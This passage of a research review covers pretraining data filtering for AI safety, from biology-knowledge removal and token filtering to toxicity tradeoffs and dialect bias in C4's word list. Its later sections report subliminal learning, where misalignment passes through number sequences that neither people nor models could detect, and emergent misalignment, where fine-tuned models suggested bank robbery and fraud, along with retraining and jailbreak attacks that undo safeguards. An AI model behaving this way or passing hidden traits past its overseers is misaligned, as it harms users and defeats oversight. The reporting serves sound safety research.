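*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, tells providers not to use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. That category includes political material such as calls to subvert the state. People must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the corpus, and at least 96% must pass. This would catch a badly contaminated corpus. But the corpus in the earlier example, with 1,000 harmful documents in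 a million, would pass without any filtering, because a sample of 4,000 would contain about four harmful documents and the standard allows 160.

### Is discarded text really worthless?

A filter's false alarms do little harm if the text they remove was of no use. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this for filters that remove poor-quality text. They trained models for many passes on random samples of Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with the output of five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and about half of the text.

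The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw text than on the output of most of the filters. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the raw text than with any filtered version, even though the researchers tested them on predicting clean English and a filter for English would have removed 72% of the raw sample. Models of this size also improved when the researchers added pages of shuffled words. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. The researchers suggest that a large model has room to store junk without disturbing what it has learned from better text.

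For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on raw text would overtake training on text from one common filter only at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for current frontier pretraining. But quality filters can discard useful text even at current scales. The Beam team found that the usual rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in its selected web pages on mathematics, code and science.

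These results don't show that harm filters are unnecessary. The study measured how well models predict text and perform on standard benchmarks, and none of its filters screened for harm. It found that models learn useful things from bad text, but a harm filter is meant to stop a model from learning certain things. The researchers also expect false statements to be an exception, since a model trained repeatedly on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it.

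The finding suggests that harmless pages removed by mistake may be more useful to large models than developers assume, although a filter that removes 2% of a corpus loses far less than one that removes 98%. The harmful documents that a filter misses may also matter more, because if a large model can learn from shuffled sentences, it might also piece together dangerous knowledge from the remaining fragments. Mohri and colleagues did not test that.

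## Can filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Anthropic's 2025 filter cut a model's above-chance accuracy on weapons questions by about a third, but the model knew very little about weapons even without filtering. A stronger experiment would use a model that clearly learns the subject from unfiltered text, and test how easily someone could teach the subject to a version trained on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, which was released in August 2025 and later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

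### Training models to be ignorant

The researchers, most of them at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with the biology questions of WMDP, the test that Anthropic also used. The questions cover laboratory techniques and biological processes that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones. A low score therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a model also lacks the dangerous knowledge.

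Their filter works in two stages. First, a program searched the whole corpus for key terms that Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, had listed from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in without further checks. The rest could include harmless pages, such as advice to cover a cough so that pathogens don't spread. Second, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 documents, checked these flagged documents and could clear them. Because the classifier processed only a small part of the corpus, it used about 0.83% as much computing as training a model.

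The strong filter skipped the classifier stage and deleted every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same during pretraining but used the classifier for midtraining, which reduced the share of documents deleted there from 9.36% to 4.96%. With both filters, the researchers preferred deleting harmless documents to missing dangerous ones.

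The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The unfiltered model answered about half of the four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. On fill-in versions without listed options, the filtered models scored close to chance. Filtering also lowered multiple-choice scores, though by less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. The researchers found no overall loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense outside biology.

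Filtering did best when the researchers trained the finished models further on text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times what the post-training protections withstood. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on the removed subject unchanged. People often adapt open-weight models to ordinary jobs, and could remove a post-training protection by accident.

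### When the answer is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a layperson but easy for anyone who had the abstract. When the researchers put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

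Leaving a subject out of training therefore offers little protection if a model has a search tool and the information is easy to find. This is a serious limit now that many models work as agents with web access. How serious it is depends on the task. The questions in this experiment were easy by design, with each answer in a short passage, whereas someone planning real harm would have to combine many papers and notice when one is wrong. The experiment didn't test whether a filtered model could help with that, though a more capable model could presumably do more of it.

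Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models helped them resist answering even when given the passage. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passage.

### Is 300 million tokens a lot?

O'Brien and colleagues say that in absolute terms it isn't. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of retraining almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing, provided suitable text is available.

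That condition may be the real obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for truly hazardous text, which would probably take scarcer expertise to collect. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects the result of training on it. So the filter mostly protects against people who have computing power but lack either the text or the knowledge to assemble it.

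Filtering could also help developers who never release their parameters. If many different attempts to bring a skill back in a model fail, that is good evidence that the skill is missing and not just hidden.

### Removing words instead of pages

Deleting whole documents is crude because a document with some harmful text can be mostly harmless. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, learned some French from stray phrases in English documents, and deleting every such document would have removed a lot of useful English text. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous skill, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

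They tried two ways of filtering out medical tokens. In the first, the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps sentences intact and gives it no direct practice at producing the tokens, but the model may still learn something from reading them. In the second, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token. This is more thorough because the model never sees the tokens, but it leaves gaps in the text.

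Finding medical tokens was harder than finding medical documents, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it weakly activated one and stood next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical, rather than just "catheter". Rathi and Radford then trained a much smaller classifier to copy these labels.

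Rathi and Radford filtered a corpus of educational web pages using a classifier that reads the words on both sides of a token. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages. They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

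Rathi and Radford express the effect as wasted computing. A filtered model predicts medical text only as well as some much cheaper model trained on unfiltered text, and the slowdown compares the two budgets:

slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, document filtering slowed the learning of medical text about 30-fold, and replacing medical tokens with placeholders slowed it over 7,000-fold. A model trained for 7,000 hours on filtered documents would be about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained for 233 hours. With placeholders, it would be about as good as an unfiltered model trained for one hour.

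The 7,000-fold slowdown sounds more dramatic than the difference in the model's predictions, because extra computing improves predictions slowly. If every tenfold increase in computing lowered the loss on medical text by 10% (a made-up rate), a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 17% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss 50% higher. The models also span only about a 100-fold range of computing, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to depend on extending a trend line well below the smallest model in the study.

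On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, while their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects stayed about the same. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, so its effects weren't entirely confined to medicine. When the researchers asked open questions about health, some answers were fluent but false, including one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

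Token removal again did best when models were retrained on medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest token-filtered models needed 13 times as much of this text as models treated with RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. Document-filtered models needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU models, far below the tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different subjects, model sizes and comparison methods, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

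### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

A model that invents medical facts is not much safer than one that knows them, so a developer would still want it to decline medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model has to understand a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other requests notably more often. The model that was shown the medical words but not trained to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

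Their explanation is that refusal becomes easy when the model only has to separate words it has practised from words it has not. That would also account for a weakness they found. Filtered models were good at telling medical text from other text but poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could train such a model to refuse a whole removed field, but would struggle to make it refuse one part and discuss another. (Toxic language behaves differently, because the individual words also occur in harmless text.)

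### What wrong labels cost

All of these results depend on labels, and the best token classifier's labels still differed from the reference labels 11% of the time. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors did less damage once there were many.

A proposed remedy for a weak classifier is to lower its threshold so that more text is filtered out. This works because a large enough model can still learn other subjects from the harmless text that remains, though it does somewhat worse on all of them.

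Token labels also had an advantage over document labels when the available labels were poor. A strong classifier trained on a weak classifier's token labels outperformed the weak one, but a strong classifier trained on the weak one's document labels did worse than it. This is encouraging for subjects where good labels are scarce, which probably include most of the dangerous ones.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be cut out

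In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) assume that some labels will always be wrong. They note that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier had a precision of only 44% at a recall of 98%, so more than half of the text it flagged was harmless. Their alternative, knowledge localisation, keeps the suspect text but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which used the idea to remove virology from a 700-million-parameter model.

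In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and treated articles according to how certain their labels were:

| Article | Reserved part | Rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Learns | Stays unchanged |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Switched off | Learns |
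| Uncertain | Learns | Learns |

The last row explains why the method tolerates mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology article changes it more than other articles do, so much of the new knowledge collects there. With an ordinary filter, the model learns everything in any article the filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

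In models trained on Wikipedia, localisation removed more biology knowledge than either of two filters, one that deleted only biology articles and a stricter one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability. It had no real advantage over filtering when the researchers taught biology back to the models. Relearning took 92 million tokens of biology text after either localisation or the stricter filter, 85 million after the looser filter and 13 million after RMU. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a model trained with localisation, like a filtered one, could still use the removed information if it appeared in the prompt.

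A related method has since worked in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else, without training a separate model for each group. When half of the training text had no labels, filtered models predicted the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training. Modular models with those modules switched off did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. Filtering remains the standard to match when every label is right, but real corpora don't have perfect labels.

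*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the data for further pretraining and putting a marker in front of them, so that the model learns the science along with a signal that it is sensitive. This suits dual-use text, where deletion would also remove legitimate science. But the knowledge stays in the model's parameters, so the approach seems a poor fit for models that anyone can download and modify.

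### Larger models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found the same in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. In both studies, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small elsewhere. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while large models learn facts that appear only in specialist text.

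As models get larger, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen even though both improve, because the unfiltered ones improve faster. For misuse, a filtered model's absolute ability matters more than how far it lags behind the unfiltered one.

There are also reasons to doubt that the trend will continue. A filter that catches the same share of harmful documents misses ten times as many in a corpus ten times as large. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted text, which found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Larger models may therefore need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might work better up to some model size and then worse, as very capable models learn from the few examples the filter misses or from material they find with search tools. The results so far are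 some evidence against these concerns, because the trend held even though the larger models also trained on more text. But the leading models have far more than 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues say they have not verified the trend in models that large or in a real product.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) improved on filtering alone in small models. It filtered medical text from a corpus, then interrupted pretraining at intervals to train the model to predict such text poorly. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical retraining to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. The trade-off with general ability improved as models grew. If these results hold for larger models, they would address one of the doubts about *Deep Ignorance*, though the method would not stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt.

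### A genome model without human viruses

Evo 2 is a large model that people use to work with DNA instead of words. It has up to 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion units of training data. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. They did so because of ethical and safety risks, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

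This kind of filtering is easier than filtering web pages because databases already record which organism a genome comes from. It also seemed to work, since Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with the measured effects. But Brixi and colleagues released the model's parameters openly, and a later study found that further training could improve some of the weakened abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the lost ability the training restored, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

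Researchers trained protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much. Most of the measured damage came from a single virus family, the retroviruses, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on many other viruses.

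The protection didn't last, because retraining on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing. Larger models cost more to retrain and needed a larger share of the original training data, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that this share shrank as language models grew. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they caution that their performance scores don't measure the ability to cause harm.

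Their cost estimate doesn't include finding the data, because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes controlling access to the small share of biological data most open to misuse, instead of leaving each developer to decide what to exclude. Access controls can't withdraw data that is already public, but new biological data is expensive and takes expertise to produce, which gives governments and laboratories a chance to decide who may use it. One finding from the protein models supports this proposal. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the model did worse mainly on those families, so it had not generalized to them from related ones.

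## Why does removing bad text not reliably remove bad behaviour?

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on almost no text about dangerous biology still lacked that knowledge after a lot of retraining. Filtering out abusive text has been less reliable. It makes a newly pretrained model less abusive, but in several experiments, models trained on the cleanest text were harder to make safe afterwards.

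In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the web corpus C4 after removing different amounts of text that a classifier had scored as toxic. Removing more of this text made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model to moderate comments. Removing the most toxic 39% of the corpus also lowered scores on general question-answering tests by 2.7% on average. The researchers say this may only reflect the loss of training data, though a quality filter that removed 54% of the corpus raised the scores slightly. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on a version of the corpus with the least toxic documents removed.

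### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed a reason. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. Models represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers measure the overlap as:

entanglement of concept i = largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

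Each v is a vector of length 1. If the entanglement is near 0, a developer can reduce toxicity without disturbing anything else. If it is near 1, reducing toxicity also reduces something unrelated, such as the use of slang. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. The researchers therefore expected a model trained on more abusive text to represent abuse more distinctly.

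The researchers tested this on models with a billion parameters. Every model trained on the same amount of clean text from C4, plus a different amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of each model's total. To see how clearly each model represented toxicity, they trained simple classifiers on the activity of its attention heads, the components that relate words to each other. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model with the most 4chan text than for the model with none. But more heads had highly accurate classifiers, which matters because the correction that worked best adjusts only the heads whose classifiers are most accurate.

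This correction, called steering, shifts the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The researchers also tried instructing the model to be respectful, training it on example answers, and training it on preference data. The table shows how toxic the models' continuations of prompts from the Toxigen dataset were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

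| Correction | Toxicity: no 4chan | Toxicity: 10% 4chan | Loss: no 4chan | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

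The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic but was less toxic after every correction. However, comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates its advantage, because strong steering damaged its predictions much more than the other model's. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of this model and strong steering of the other, which gave similar losses. The toxicity scores were then 8 and 20 on Toxigen, but 14 and 13 on a second set of prompts, where the advantage disappeared. Preference training gives better evidence, because it cut toxicity on the second set to 13 with 4chan text and only to 30 without it, at nearly the same loss.

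Li and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of characters designed to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests to the 4chan model and 46% of those to the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the text, though the researchers expect the best share to differ for other models. Ordinary web text already contains some abuse, so their result is a stronger reason to keep some of it than to collect more.

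### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, looked for something better to do with harmful pages than delete them. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, using a language model and a small classifier and keeping the higher of the two scores. Another model then rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. One original page was little more than the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains racism. (The opening of that version mentions neither the town nor the year, so rewriting can lose facts too.)

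The researchers converted the worst pages, those with scores of 4 and 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a marker at random points in harmful text so the model would learn to expect the marker near such text.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave each one ordinary safety training. After this, even the model pretrained on raw web text complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests. Then they trained the models on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful, and tested them again. The table shows how often each model complied in this second test.

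| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 23.0% |
| Markers added, and used to choose safer wording | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did five points worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think it had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. The difference is modest, and the filter was unusually strict, since it also removed pages with a score of 1, but deleting the pages clearly didn't help.

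Each later step builds on the previous ones, so its separate contribution depends partly on the order. The paper says moral lessons brought the largest gain, but its numbers don't support this. The drop from that step was 2.1 points in the chart and an implied 5.1 in the text, compared with 10.2 from rewriting and 8.5 from refusals.

The largest drop came with the markers, which also required changing how the model generates text. The program keeps several drafts of an answer, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is more likely. This works only because the model was trained on harmful text and learned to associate it with the marker. When the researchers introduced the marker after pretraining, the model complied with about 30% of requests. The method suits a company that runs its own model, but anyone who downloads the model can skip the check.

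### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, several of the same researchers tested whether a model should train on safe pages for a while before it trains on the rewritten pages and refusals. They pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced this material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all.

With ordinary text generation, the newly pretrained models were safest when safety measures began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. The model that read only safe pages throughout was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. When the program used markers to choose between drafts, including them from the beginning was generally better, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what they meant. Even then, starting at 20% or 60% protected better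 against specially designed strings of characters.

A model that starts later also sees less of the safety material, so the study doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone can't explain why starting at 20% sometimes worked better than starting at 0%. The researchers suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety. Their results show that safe pages alone are worse than safe pages followed by rewritten ones, but not whether they are worse than no filtering, because the study didn't include a model trained on raw web text.

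### Knowledge and propensity

These findings seem to conflict with the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call speculation. Precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact, comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular document, so a model that knows ordinary words and has read about people quarrelling can still write an insult. Rathi and Radford's results on refusal fit this explanation, since the words in toxic text also occur in harmless text.

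O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on the models from *Safety Pretraining*. After about 1,200 steps of training on 3,900 examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant on average than versions of the unfiltered one. The models trained without dangerous biology had resisted for up to 10,000 steps, but the two sets of models differ in size and training, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The filtered *Safety Pretraining* models were also particularly easy to corrupt just by putting a few examples of obedience in the prompt.

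The results from Tice and colleagues fit this account less well. Removing text about AI made their model pick the misaligned option less often, even though a tendency to choose badly is a propensity. Perhaps a model can learn rudeness from almost any writing about people, but learns what to expect of an AI assistant mostly from writing about AI. Some propensities may therefore depend on a recognisable kind of text.

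The experiments also measured different things. Longpre and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Tice and colleagues all found that filtering changed how a newly pretrained model behaved by default. The disappointing results mostly came later, when researchers trained the models further or attacked them. Filtering seems able to change a model's default behaviour, but not to prevent the old behaviour from returning, because its return requires no new information.

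The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, and that the relationship between training data and the resulting capabilities is not fully understood. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar view, but lists niche scientific topics alongside propensities as cases where filtering has not produced durable protection. This fits poorly with O'Brien and colleagues' explanation, since facts about a niche topic also come from few documents. Perhaps filtering a whole field works better because it also removes the related text from which a model could infer or quickly relearn a missing fact.

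*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports that work on pretraining data has produced strong safeguards against harmful propensities as well as capabilities. But its citations include *Safety Pretraining* and Tice and colleagues' experiments, in which adding text helped more than removing it.

### Traits hidden in numbers

All of these methods require a person or a classifier to recognise harmful text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case where neither could. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They removed any output that wasn't in a strict number format, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, although the sequences never mentioned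 them.

The same thing happened with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, or kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Language models could not reliably detect the hidden traits in the data, and the researchers found no sign of them when they read examples themselves.

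The trait generally passed only between models with the same starting point. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed it to copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass it to each other, probably because OpenAI built both from the same earlier version. So the numbers don't seem to contain a message that every model could decode.

Cloud and colleagues prove that a small enough training step on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting point towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose that the student has the original parameters and the teacher's differ from them by a small amount d. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how a model's output changes when its parameters change. The two outputs then differ by about Jd. A training step of size η that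 reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, and the part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher. If the models had different starting points, d would be large and the approximation would fail. The argument doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because that teacher's preference for owls came from a prompt, not from a change to its parameters.

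In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) question how much this matters in practice. LoRA is a common way to train a model further that uses little compute. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called its rank. In one test, Qwen2.5 initially mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. Training it on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves raised this to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the parameters instead.

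The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The student model that reached 50.4% had the same system prompt in training and testing. Without that prompt in testing, it reached only 12.9%. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. That seems fair for the open-weight models they studied. But the original experiments found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them. Nief and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, not misalignment. LoRA is widely used, so an effect that depends on it could still be common.

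The risk is probably greatest when a developer trains a model on text generated by a closely related model. A model pretrained from scratch shares no starting point with the model that wrote its synthetic documents. For later stages of training, generating the text with a model from a different family seems like a sensible precaution.

### Bad advice about cars

Sometimes a reader could find the fault in each document but would not predict how training on those documents changes the model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

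Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it in models trained on bad advice about eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model with 44 questions that might reveal misalignment. In response to one about making money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on good advice did not become misaligned.

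Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. This makes filtering harder, because a plausible mistake about brakes contains nothing that a toxicity classifier would flag. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Some of these models then produced written reasoning that mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

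Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to find medical words, and found a feature they call the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a related pattern in a Qwen model before any harmful training. Blocking this pattern during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

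The bad advice therefore seems to bring out a character the model had already learned in earlier training. A filter could in principle remove the text the model learned it from, but malicious characters appear throughout fiction, history and the news. How harmful material is presented may also matter. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code pushed the model further towards misalignment than a step on the same code with an educational framing. This fits the benefit Maini and colleagues found from rewriting pages.

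*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later reported the effect in every model and subject tested. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted which answers would go wrong.

Much of the evidence also comes from deliberately wrong answers written by models. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that training had made slightly incoherent or that were slightly misaligned to begin with. Training on a mixture of good and bad advice caused misalignment only when the bad share was large enough. Web corpora mix bad advice with a lot of good advice, so the danger is probably greater in a small post-training dataset than in pretraining.

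It also took only 200 good examples to completely remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A developer still has to notice the problem, and inspecting the model may work better for this than inspecting the data. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active before the model's answers to the 44 questions showed any misalignment.

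## Whose writing do harm filters remove by mistake?

Harm filters can delete harmless writing, and this affects some people more than others. Abusers use slurs, sexual insults and the names of minority groups, and the people they abuse use many of the same words to describe themselves, tease friends or report the abuse. A filter based only on the words a page contains removes both kinds of writing.

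Classifiers acquire the same fault from their training examples. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace it to two causes. A lot of toxic text attacks minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in the examples labelled toxic. Annotators who don't know a dialect also mistake it for abuse. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used toxicity classifier on the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady", which scored 0.68. With "Muslim" in place of "Christian", the score was 0.90. A developer who removed everything above 0.7 would keep the first sentence and delete the second.

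### The C4 word list

The best-documented case is C4. Its builders started from an April 2019 crawl and deleted every page that contained any term from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without the word list. The list had removed about 8% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. The researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, and only 31% were in groups with largely sexual content. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

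Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample of the removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. So the list correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. (African American English is a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people.) A program trained on tweets assigned these labels by guessing each document's dialect from its words. It may have labeled some documents African American English partly because they contained words on the list, which would inflate the 42%.

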